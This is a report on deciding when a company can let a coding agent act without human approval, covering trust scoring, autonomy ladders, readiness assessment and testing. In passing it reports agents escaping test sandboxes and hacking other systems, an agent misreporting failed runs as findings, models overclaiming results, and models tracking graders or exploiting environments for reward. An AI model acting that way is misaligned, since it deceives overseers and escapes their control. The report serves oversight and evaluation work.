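For many customers, the authority gate is just a setting. Coding agents can offer permission modes that range from asking before each action to acting alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes such a range by the user's role, which shifts from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as the agent gains autonomy. The coding company's proposal would turn its engineers from approvers into observers.

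An engineer can make that change in seconds, perhaps because the requests have become annoying. Even the most restrictive mode protects the company only if people read the requests, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless ones in a row may not read the next one carefully.

Some companies now describe ways to base an agent's permissions on its past performance. In *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon Web Services proposes scoring each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. The score places the agent in one of four tiers. To move up, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of the higher tier's range.

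| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | None, since every agent starts here | Read and list information |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Use everything, with checks only afterwards |

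An agent moves up only after staying above the entry score for the whole 50-action window. The five-point margin stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. An agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum or the system detects malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent is reading.

The best part of the design is that a separate gateway enforces the restrictions, so they do not depend on the agent's cooperation. The gateway sits between the agent and its tools, checks every request against the rules for the agent's tier, and refuses anything the rules do not allow. It also hides tools the tier forbids outright. If one agent passes work to another, the lower of their two tiers applies, so an agent on probation cannot get a trusted one to delete files for it.

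AWS adds another gate, which tests an agent whenever developers change its prompt, configuration or tools. The tests use tasks with known answers and include attempts to trick the agent into leaking data. A single unauthorized tool call during those attempts blocks the release. Retesting after each change helps because agents change faster than hardware, but the tests might not run if a supplier changes the underlying model without announcing it.

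The rules for promotion are much less convincing. AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template and reports no results from using them. Safety also counts for only a fifth of the total score, so an agent can qualify for the top tier even if operators reject many of its proposed actions. If they reject 19%, its safety score cannot exceed 81, but with perfect marks on everything else it could still score 96.2 overall, enough for the top tier. Only the separate safety minimum could keep it out, and AWS does not say how high that should be.

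Fifty actions is also a very short record. At 500 changes a month, the coding agent would complete them in about three days. In the earlier example, the company should keep human approval if the agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 changes, but drop it if the rate is one in 5,000. If mistakes occur independently, the agent has about a 95% chance of making none in 50 changes at the higher rate and about 99% at the lower rate, so 50 changes without a serious mistake barely help the company decide whether to drop approval.

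Another weakness of the early tiers is that an agent on probation can only read and list information, so its first promotion is based on a record with no write actions. In the next tier, humans must approve high-risk actions, which reduces the danger as long as the system identifies those actions correctly.

No one has to approve a promotion in this design, so whoever sets the thresholds has in effect approved every future promotion that meets them. AWS treats the thresholds as configuration, which gives anyone who can edit that configuration much of the power of a decision authority. A company could avoid this by using the score as evidence and requiring a named person to approve each move into the top two tiers. Demotion could stay automatic, since doing it by mistake usually wastes some time, whereas a mistaken promotion can do lasting harm.

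### Public rules

Governments have mostly focused on model developers. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York. Weaknesses in these voluntary frameworks therefore matter beyond the companies that wrote them.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its own gate by evaluating general-purpose AI models, restricting their access to the EU market and fining their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

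The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

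If those lawyers are right, the Commission could control a model's release but not the testing before it. Leaving developers some freedom in testing makes sense because a capability gate is worthless without realistic tests, and a realistic hacking test needs systems to attack. That reason is much weaker once a test reaches computers whose owners never agreed to take part.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation to go further by requiring risk assessment, testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also proposes pacing frontier development and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over improving AI. A legal speed limit could turn Anthropic's automated-research threshold from a warning into a gate, but lawmakers would first need a definition that people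 outside the company could check.

The coding company has to set its own conditions for when its engineers can stop approving changes. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not cover that decision, and neither would Amodei's proposals. A regulator can find a model acceptable to sell without knowing anything about the company's payment code, its rollback tool or how carefully its engineers read what they approve.

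## Defining the levels of autonomy and what must be assessed

Before the coding company can set conditions for a promotion, it has to write down what the promotion would allow the agent to do. Suppose the company now uses the agent on more of its software, so the agent drafts about 500 production changes a week. The company might define four levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
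|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a change | An engineer reads it, then applies it or sends it back |
| 2 | Applies a change after approval | An engineer approves or rejects every change beforehand |
| 3 | Applies a change by itself | Engineers review a sample afterwards |
| 4 | Applies changes by itself within set limits | People see only alerts |

The agent is now at level 1, and the manager proposes moving it straight to level 3. Skipping level 2 adds a risk that is easy to overlook. At level 1 the agent cannot alter the live system, so a bad draft reaches customers only if an engineer applies it. At level 2 the agent can alter the live system, so the company needs a control that stops it from doing so without approval. At level 3 a similar control has to keep it out of the payment code. A few weeks at level 2 would test such controls while engineers still read every change.

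### Writing a level that two assessors would read the same way

The entries in the table are too vague to use in an assessment. Suppose the company's policy describes level 3 as "the agent applies low-risk changes and engineers spot-check them". One assessor might count a new discount banner as low-risk because it is only text, while another might disagree because it commits the company to a price. They could also disagree about whether five reviews a week amount to spot-checking.

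Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, offer a template for avoiding this. They reviewed research on agents that run computer networks and cloud services, and they propose writing each level as a contract with five parts:

C = (T, R, G, U, B)

T is the set of tools the agent may use, divided into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. R is the evidence the agent must collect before it acts, and G is the set of checks it cannot bypass. U covers how changes go live, how people undo them and what records the system keeps. B sets budgets for cost, time and risk. The agent has kept to the contract if its log contains the required evidence and a passed check for every executed action, and shows that the agent stayed within budget and followed the rules in U.

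The advantage of this approach is that assessors can check a log, where they might otherwise rely on a general impression of the agent. They still need precise entries. For level 3, the company could write these:

| Item | Level 3 for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Edit and release text, images and layout in the website folder |
| Operating limits | At most 100 lines per change and 60 releases a day; no access to prices, payment code, customer data or its own permission settings |
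| Human role | An engineer on the rota reviews a random 10% of each day's changes by the end of the next working day, and can stop the agent without asking anyone |
| Reversibility | Only changes whose effects the rollback tool can undo within ten minutes |
| Duration | No task runs for more than two hours; the permission expires after 90 days, or sooner if the model, instructions or tools change |

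The reversibility entry refers to effects because restoring old code does not always undo what the new code did. An engineer can bring back yesterday's version of a sign-up page in minutes, but cannot recall an email that today's version sent to 10,000 customers.

Duration covers both how long the agent may work without stopping and how long the company's permission lasts. If the permission has an expiry date, it continues only if someone deliberately renews it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a similar "autonomy certificate", which an outside body would issue for one configuration of an agent in one environment. The developer would have to renew it after changing the configuration or the environment.

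The company can test its wording by giving two engineers the same month's log and asking each, separately, which changes level 3 would have allowed. Wherever their answers differ, the definition probably needs rewriting.

### How the published ladders compare

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five user roles, each with less control than the one before. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over. An approver handles only consequential actions and obstacles the agent cannot get past, such as a missing password. An observer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

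In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) propose autonomy levels for coding agents. At L0, the agent suggests code and a person applies it. At L1, it edits files in a workspace under human approval. At L2, it no longer needs approval for each step, and people review only the work that lacks proof or has conflicting evidence. At L3, it runs several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work, while people audit samples. The agent merges and deploys code only at L4, within a policy that people set.

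*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes readiness levels for business agents in general, starting with an experimental agent confined to a test environment. A level 1 agent finds and summarizes information, and a level 2 agent prepares actions for human approval. A level 3 agent can take limited actions within defined authority. A level 4 agent can carry out whole approved workflows, but this requires much stronger controls, including continuous monitoring and records that let assessors replay a decision.

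| Company's level | User's role | *Soei* | *CAGE-1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: proposes | Approver | L0 | Level 2 |
| 2: acts after approval | Approver | L1, but with permission to deploy | Level 2 |
| 3: acts, with a sample reviewed | Between approver and observer | The oversight of L3 with the permissions of L4 | Level 3 or 4, depending on the controls |
| 4: acts, with alerts only | Observer | L4 | Level 3 or 4, depending on the controls |

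The match is poor because each ladder combines permissions, oversight and controls differently. The user roles do not separate the company's levels 1 and 2, because an engineer reads every change at both. In *Soei*, an agent cannot deploy until the top level, whereas the company's agent would deploy from level 2. A supplier's statement that its agent is "suitable for level 3" therefore means very little until the buyer knows which ladder the supplier used and what that level permits.

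These ladders are still mostly proposals. The user roles have the firmest basis in practice, because *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* matches them to products available by June 2025. The certificates and the accompanying test, called an assisted evaluation, are only ideas. In that test, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person helps a little more in each round until it reaches that rate, and the amount of help determines its level. The test could show how much help an agent needs, but it would give the highest level to any agent that succeeded alone, even one designed to ask before every action. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

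Khan and K S collected data from 45 working sessions of a single developer, but they used it to test their recording software and did not promote any agents using the ladder. Sure illustrates *CAGE-1* with invented cases. In their review, Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that make changes. They describe their own contract as a template that nobody has validated at every level. A company can borrow good questions from all of these, but it has no evidence yet that any of them puts the boundaries in the right places.

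### Replacing "demonstrated" and "validated"

The standard definitions of TRLs 4 and 5 depend on the word "validation", and those of TRLs 6 and 7 on "demonstration". Neither word specifies what the developers tested, how closely the conditions matched real use, how many times they ran the test, or what result they would have counted as failure. Two honest assessors can therefore interpret the same definition differently, and people running a programme under pressure have a reason to prefer the interpretation that is easier to satisfy.

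The US Navy's Columbia-class submarine shows how differently people can interpret such words. According to GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017), officials described the motor technology for the submarine's electric drive as proven, based on 20 years of development and tests of a smaller prototype. GAO wanted a full-size prototype tested at full power, which the Navy had not yet done. It was reasonable to worry about the difference in scale. For an earlier electric-drive ship, the Zumwalt destroyer, the Navy had tested only half of the power and propulsion system on land. It discovered performance problems well after installation, when it ran the whole system at full power.

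The word "verified" poses the same difficulty in software. Khan and K S measured how often a coding agent finished editing without any check on its last edit. Their first rules, which recognized mainly conventional software tests, put the figure at 42.1%. When they also counted other checks, such as running the edited script or opening the page in a browser, the figure for the same work fell to 25.1%. Even the better rules record only that a check ran, so a failed check still counts as verification.

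For a TRL rating, GAO asks assessors to judge separately whether the technology performed as required and whether it did so often enough to rule out luck. The word "demonstrated" conflates the two. GAO also asks for a record of how the test conditions differed from real use. The company can apply these checks to a vague criterion such as "The rollback tool has been validated for the agent's changes."

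| What the vague criterion leaves open | Testable version |
|---|---|
| What the company tests | The rollback tool and alert rules now in production; any change to either cancels the result |
| Conditions | A copy of the production system handling at least 1,000 page requests a second |
| Cases | 20 faulty changes, drawn at random from the past two years' website incidents |
| Who runs the test | An engineer outside the agent's team |
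| What counts as success | In all 20 cases, the previous version is serving every request within ten minutes, with no manual help |
| Date | Within 30 days before the gate |

The numbers are placeholders, and 20 trials may well be too few. But the company can't work out how many trials it needs until the criterion defines a trial and a failure.

### Capability and readiness

Capability is what an agent can do, while readiness is whether an organization can safely let the agent do it in a particular job, with particular permissions and people around it. Sure gives the example of a finance agent asked to pay a registered supplier $75,000. The agent can prepare the payment correctly, but company policy requires another approval for payments above $50,000, and nobody has given it. The agent would pass a test of preparing payments, but readiness also depends on whether anything would stop the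 payment from going out without that approval.

*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) cites case studies of commercial systems that were at TRL 9, the highest level, but scored as low as 1 on a readiness scale that also covered AI-specific risks.

So the company has to assess the whole system, including the model, its instructions, tools and permissions, the monitoring, the rollback tool and the people who supervise. It can use GAO's method for finding critical elements to decide which parts need close attention. The method starts with a breakdown of the complete system, so that assessors consider every part before excluding any. They then ask two sets of questions about each part.

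The technical questions include whether the part is new or modified, whether it will do something beyond its original purpose, whether it will work in a different environment, and whether it could interact badly with other systems. The programme questions include whether the part's requirements are uncertain, whether it directly affects something the system must do, and whether a poor understanding of it could seriously affect cost, schedule or performance. A part that gets at least one "yes" in each set goes on the initial list, which the assessors then confirm or change.

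| Part | Why it is critical at level 3 |
|---|---|
| Model | It writes changes that customers may see before any engineer does |
| Instructions | They now have to cover cases that a reviewer used to catch |
| Tools | The agent has never used the release command |
| Permissions | The block on payment code was built for engineers, who would normally stop and ask |
| Monitoring | It was designed to detect crashes, and now has to detect a page that loads properly but is wrong |
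| Rollback | It takes over part of the reviewer's job |
| Supervisors | Reviewing a sample after release is new work for them |

The company could leave out its image-compression program because the agent would use it exactly as engineers do, and record that reason. GAO also suggests keeping a separate list of "watch items", which are not critical now but could become so. An announcement that the supplier plans to retire the current model would belong on that list.

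GAO advises naming the technology, at a testable level, rather than the function it serves. "The rule that rejects any change to the payment folder" is a good entry, while "safe deployment" is a poor one because nobody can test it as a single thing.

### A list that was too short

The main danger of the method is that a risky part never gets onto the list. Nobody then rates that part, and the final report can look reassuring because of the omission.

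This happened with the Columbia class, which the Navy expected to cost $128 billion to develop and buy. The Navy's 2015 readiness assessment listed two critical technologies, a classified system in the stern and a device for removing carbon dioxide from the air. GAO found four others that met its criteria: the electric drive, the nuclear reactor, the missile compartment, and the propulsor (which does the job of a propeller) with the stern equipment around it.

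The Navy's team defined critical technologies more narrowly than GAO did. It counted a technology as critical only if it was a "technology development effort", a term the team never defined. The team agreed that the electric drive affected operational requirements and was new and unproven, but did not list it as critical because it did not consider the drive a development effort. The team did not assess the reactor because it belonged to a different office, Naval Reactors, and the team looked only at technologies under the submarine programme's own office.

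In the Navy's defence, it had followed a plan that the Defense Department approved, and GAO published its guide only after the assessment. The Navy was also managing the risks of three of the four missing technologies under other plans. But the assessment informed the department's certification to Congress that the technology was ready, and it contained no ratings for the four. The next required report on the technology was not due until after a production review in May 2020. By then the Navy expected to have asked Congress for another $8.7 billion.

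It is much harder to say whether the short list made the submarine late. By September 2024 the first boat was on course to be delivered more than a year late and hundreds of millions of dollars over its planned cost, according to GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2024). GAO pointed to persistent design and construction problems, which a longer list might not have prevented. Defense Daily's *GAO Outlines Columbia Technology And Schedule Issues* gives some support to GAO's earlier concerns, reporting that several technologies GAO had called critical were still immature at a later review and that manufacturing problems had delayed the first production-representative motor. But the Navy had considered the reactor mature since 2018, so leaving it off the list may have done little harm.

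The coding company could make both of the Navy's mistakes. If it assesses only "AI components", it will leave out the rollback tool. If it assesses only what the agent's own team runs, it may leave out the monitoring, which another team owns, and the model, which belongs to a supplier. The company can guard against this by following one change from the first request to the customer's screen and back through a rollback, listing everything the change depends on. GAO describes a similar practice at the US Department of Energy's nuclear clean-up office, which traces the flow of material through a plant because the usual breakdown of a project can miss parts.

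### Whether the supervisors are ready

The people who work with an agent also need to be assessed, but they are easy to overlook because they are not part of what its developers build. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose making human readiness one of five criteria for military AI. They would ask whether operators are trained, whether they understand the system's limits, and whether procedures make clear when the system may act alone. They warn that people can trust automation too much or too little. They support their proposal with argument more than measurement, but their questions suit the coding company well.

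The company should first check whether reviewers have enough time. At 12 minutes each, 500 reviews take 100 hours a week, the full-time work of two and a half engineers. If the company sets aside only 40 hours, reviewers get less than five minutes per change. They may begin approving changes they have not properly read, and level 2 then offers little more protection than level 3. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. It also suggests that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its users do not share, could exploit inattentive approvers to gain more autonomy.

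Better information can help reviewers use the time they have. Bilal and colleagues suggest giving them a standard package instead of a chat transcript. It would contain the proposed change, the conditions that must hold before release, the required checks, a plan for releasing the change in stages, the triggers for undoing it, and links to the evidence. They acknowledge that a good package does not guarantee a good decision.

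Each level also requires different skills. An approver at level 2 has just read the change and knows what it should do. At level 4, an engineer may get an alert at night about a change no one has read, in code the team hasn't edited for months. Experience of approving changes is weak evidence that this engineer can diagnose the fault. A testable criterion for level 4 might require everyone on the rota to have stopped the agent and restored the previous version in an unannounced drill within the past three months.

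### The weakest part and its exceptions

Once the company has rated each critical element, it needs a rule for combining the ratings. Like NASA, GAO uses the lowest rating as the overall rating, and it explicitly rejects averaging. Vasquez and colleagues apply the same rule to AI, so a mature component joined to a new prototype gets the prototype's rating.

As with AWS's score for agents, an average can hide a serious gap. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness index that combines four scores out of 100, for the agent's behaviour, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the organization's control over it. The index is the geometric mean of the four scores (the fourth root of their product), which penalizes low scores more heavily than an ordinary average does. An agent that scores 90 on the first three and only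 30 on control would still get 68, compared with an ordinary average of 75.

Bousetouane, who works at the company behind the index, recognizes the problem and adds "hard blocks", which keep the final score below the pass mark when there are certain defects, such as a breach of the limits on tool use, however good the other scores are. A simpler gate would require a minimum score on every critical element and skip the combined score.

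Assessors also need a rule for missing evidence. Bousetouane's index blocks release when required evidence is missing, which is the better rule for a gate. Vasquez and colleagues lower a rating only if a description of the system reveals a gap, and do not lower it for missing information. That is reasonable for classifying projects from written descriptions that may leave out a lot, but it would be dangerous at a gate, because a team could protect its rating by not testing the rollback tool.

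A system can also be worse than its weakest part. If seven parts each work 99% of the time, fail independently and are all necessary, the whole system works only about 93% of the time. Parts that work individually can also be incompatible. The monitoring might reliably detect a bad page within 30 minutes, and the rollback tool might reliably restore any version from the past 20 minutes. Each would pass its own test, but if the monitoring took 25 minutes to detect a bad page, the tool could no longer restore the previous version. NASA's lower rating for untested combinations allows for this.

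When one safeguard backs up another, the company could accept a weaker result from each than it would from either one alone. If automated tests catch 90% of faulty changes and monitoring catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get through both. But monitoring may catch a smaller share of the faults that the tests missed, because those are often the hardest to detect. A backup may also do less than the part it replaces. The Navy had existing equipment as a fallback for two components of the submarine's classified stern system, but GAO reported that using it would leave the submarine short of its requirements.

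The most useful exception for the company is to request autonomy over a narrower scope. If the rollback tool can restore web pages but not databases, that limitation does not count against an agent that cannot touch databases. The company could promote the agent to level 3 for page text and keep it at level 1 for everything else. Vasquez and colleagues also rate a system within its stated scope, as long as the restriction is included in the description. If the approval is worded only as "website changes", evidence about page text is not enough to support the broader claim.

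## Testing an agent in conditions that represent its job

The company now wants level 3 for page text, images and layout, and level 1 for everything else, which is a narrow enough request to test. But editing tidy sample pages on an empty test site shows little about how the agent would perform on a live site where two other people are editing the same page.

### Deriving a relevant environment

To build a relevant environment, the team should identify the likely failures before designing the tests. The company already has most of the material in engineers' recorded reasons for rejecting drafts and in incident reports about the website. The team can also go through the list of critical elements and ask what could make each one fail in live use.

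| Condition in real use | How it could cause a failure | How the test reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague requests | The agent guesses which of two campaigns a banner belongs to | Use requests exactly as staff wrote them |
| Requests outside the limits | A "text change" alters a price | Include requests the agent should decline or pass to an engineer |
| Other people's work | An engineer edits the same page at the same time | Apply that day's other edits at the times they happened |
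| Faulty tools | The preview shows an old version of the page | Make the preview fail or lag in some runs |
| Hostile text | A customer review contains instructions aimed at the agent | Plant such text in pages the agent reads |
| No reviewer | A mistake stays on the site and later changes build on it | Run a week's changes in order without correcting any |

The last condition is easy to miss. At level 1 an engineer corrects each mistake before the next change, so the agent has never worked on a site that still contains its earlier mistakes. A test that resets the site after every task also leaves this condition out.

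Tests also often omit requests that the agent should decline. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve benchmarks for agents that analyse satellite images and maps, and found that only three included impossible tasks. On one of those three, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Both models are old by now, but newer ones could have the same problem.

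Suppose one coding agent handles 98% of proper requests correctly but declines only 20% of the requests it should decline. A second handles 94% correctly and declines 90%. The first agent scores higher on a test made up entirely of proper requests. But if the agent should decline one request in ten, the first gets 90.2% right overall and the second 93.6%. The first agent's mistakes are also more dangerous, because most of them are actions outside its limits.

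Angelidis and colleagues derive their impossible tasks from the ways satellite mapping fails. Cloud may cover the area, no satellite may have passed over since the disaster, or the image may be too coarse. For example, a tester can ask the agent to find an object less than a metre wide in an image with ten-metre resolution.

A test built this way has a much higher share of difficult cases than an ordinary week, so its overall failure rate doesn't predict the rate in live use. Suppose the agent fails 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of difficult ones. If half the test cases are difficult, it fails 10.5% of the test. If only 5% of live requests are difficult, it will fail about 2% of those it receives in live use. The team should report the two rates separately, then estimate the live failure rate by weighting them by the proportions of ordinary and difficult requests in the company's own queue.

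### From benchmark to limited live use

The safest and cheapest tests are usually the least like the job, so it makes sense to start with them and move toward realistic conditions in stages. Angelidis and colleagues propose such a sequence for agents that map disasters. Rescue teams rely on these maps, so a confident wrong map can lead to deaths, while a declined request delays the teams by minutes. The table compares their protocol with a similar one for the coding agent.

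| Stage | Coding agent | Crisis-mapping agent | What the mapping agent must show to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Published coding tasks | Prepared tasks, some impossible, each run five times | Stable results and enough correct refusals |
| Sandbox | A private copy of the website and its release system | No separate stage | Not applicable |
| Replay | Last year's requests, with the site restored to that date | Past emergencies, compared with the maps analysts delivered | Results within the mapping service's quality limits |
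| Shadow running | Today's requests, with engineers still making every release | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Sustained performance across types of emergency |
| Limited live use | Text on a few quiet pages | Maps that go through normal quality control, then minor sub-tasks without approval | Few rejections over a set period; any drift in performance ends the permission |

The protocol is still a proposal, and it leaves the numerical thresholds to the emergency service. According to Angelidis and colleagues, no mapping agent has formally passed even the benchmark stage, and nobody has published a replay or shadow-running study of one.

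A benchmark is good for comparing models cheaply and dropping weak ones. It is much weaker evidence of whether an agent can do a particular job, partly because some benchmarks count a finished task as a successful one. Angelidis and colleagues examined one agent framework with a reported success rate of 79.7%, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. Task length also matters. On DORA, a disaster benchmark, the best agent trailed an expert's worked solution by 7 percentage points when the task needed two or three tool calls, and by 56 points when it needed eleven or more. A benchmark result is useful for judging readiness only if the scoring checks the finished work and the tasks are about as long as the real ones.

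In a sandbox, the agent can carry out its actions without affecting customers, so this is the best place to provoke serious failures. The team can order the agent to edit the payment folder and see whether the edit is blocked, or break the preview server halfway through a task. A sandbox cannot show how often such things happen in live use, and its results apply to the live site only where the permissions, release command and rollback tool are the same. The sandbox also has to contain the agent, and it may not. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on agents that attempted exploits on its website during another organization's evaluation.

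Replay tests an agent on real past requests. The company restores its website, documentation and tools to a past date, gives the agent that day's requests, and compares the agent's changes with the ones engineers released. Later knowledge is hard to keep out. If the style guide contains a rule added after a later incident, the agent may avoid a mistake it would have made at the time. The archives that Angelidis and colleagues want to use are public, so a model's training data may include the finished maps.

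The archived answer can also be wrong. On DORA, even the expert solutions were right only 80.5% of the time, using the same image-analysis tools as the agents, so someone has to examine each disagreement before counting it against the agent. Replay also works badly when the agent does something new, such as asking the marketing team which campaign they meant, because the archive contains no reply.

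A strong replay result justifies using engineers' time for shadow running, in which the agent makes decisions on current cases but only people's decisions take effect. The coding agent's job is already close to this, since engineers judge every draft. The company only needs the agent to record, for each draft, whether it would have released the change or asked an engineer. Engineers should not see that record before they decide, because it could influence them.

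Suppose 250 of one week's drafts fall within the proposed limits for level 3.

| | Engineer accepted | Engineer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would have released | 194 | 6 |
| Agent would have asked | 30 | 20 |

If asking counts as a rejection, the agent and the engineers agree on 214 drafts (85.6%). An agent that released everything would have agreed with them on 224 (89.6%), but it would have put 26 changes that the engineers rejected on the live site instead of six. The decision authority should therefore look at the 200 changes the agent would have released, of which the engineers rejected six (3%), and at how serious those six were. Angelidis and colleagues similarly propose measuring useful refusals and analysts' time saved alongside agreement.

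During shadow running, the agent never uses the release command and always continues from a site that engineers have corrected, so only live use can test how it handles releases and how it works from a site that may contain its own mistakes. The company might begin by letting the agent release text changes on a few low-traffic pages, with engineers reviewing every change after release at first and later only a sample. This would show whether monitoring catches real mistakes and whether reviewers can keep up. It would show little about rare failures and nothing about pages outside the trial.

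Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a useful rule for deciding whether an earlier result still counts. A piece of evidence e supports an agent's authority at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the system and its surroundings. A replay may be valid, in the sense that the team ran it properly, but no longer applicable once the supplier replaces the model. Changes outside the agent matter as well. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption can make those tests inapplicable even though the agent is exactly the same. Shajari has tried the approach only in simulated trading, but the company can apply the rule by hand. For each result it wants to carry to the next stage, the team would write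 down what has changed since the test and which later test covers the difference.

### Test scores and real work

To compare agents with its own staff, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

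In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded agents' work against lists of requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant Epoch could hand over the task. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A company comparing them only on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, where they were roughly tied, would have missed this difference.

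A score of 65% does not mean that a task is two-thirds automated, because the agents may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that made the work usable. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

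Epoch's results somewhat understate how well agents can do its work as a whole. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. Allowing only one attempt also makes the test stricter than the coding agent's present job, in which an engineer can send a draft back. But it is the right test for level 3, where nobody would send a draft back before customers saw it.

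Scores on realistic work also vary widely with the tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The same model fully solved only 3% of the 91 office tasks covered in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Its successor, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of coding work drawn from companies' private software in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), though that benchmark has only ten tasks. These percentages are already out of date because Anthropic has since released a stronger model, but they still show why the coding company needs cases from its own website.

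The Decoder also reports that stronger models fail in ways that are harder to notice. They meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources. This is a problem for level 3, where reviewers see a tenth of the changes and may read them quickly. A better agent could make fewer mistakes while its reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

The company also can't rely on the agent's own account of its work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent research paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise." Hong found that models also preferred their own output to better human work. If the company uses a model to grade drafts, engineers should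 grade some of the same drafts without seeing the model's grades.

### When the agent responds to the test

Better test conditions and stricter grading may not be enough if an agent realizes it is in a test. Some agents may behave well mainly because they expect a grade.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that, during training, versions of several leading models reason unprompted about what their grader will reward. It cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5, that model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect its behaviour.

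These figures come from training, so they do not measure how often a finished agent recognizes a customer's test. But they make it unsafe to assume it never does. A test report at a gate should therefore list details the agent might have used to recognize the test, such as invented company names or a website with no visitors.

Recognizing a test would matter little if the agent behaved the same way regardless. Højmark and colleagues measured whether models change their behaviour to please a grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the Python language, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions:

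grader gap = rate when the grader wants them − rate when the developer wants them

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer's preference would have a negative gap, and one influenced by neither would have a gap of about zero. The reversal is important because a single copy might use more list comprehensions simply from exposure to so much text about them.

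Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents instead set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small. The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. For example, one model's gap rose from 33 to 86 points after Redwood Research trained it to cheat on its tasks.

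Højmark and colleagues then ran tests of honesty, which are more relevant to a gate. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, even though it needs that tool to finish its task. The late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded much more than the early version's did. A model like that could pass every honesty test by correctly guessing that the tester wanted honesty.

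These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the model is now old, so the study does not show how strongly current agents behave this way. It does weaken the agent's good record at level 1 as evidence that it is ready for level 3. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor on live work as a grader, and by that definition the engineer who reads every draft is a grader too. The agent's good record might depend partly on that engineer, who would no longer review most changes at level 3.

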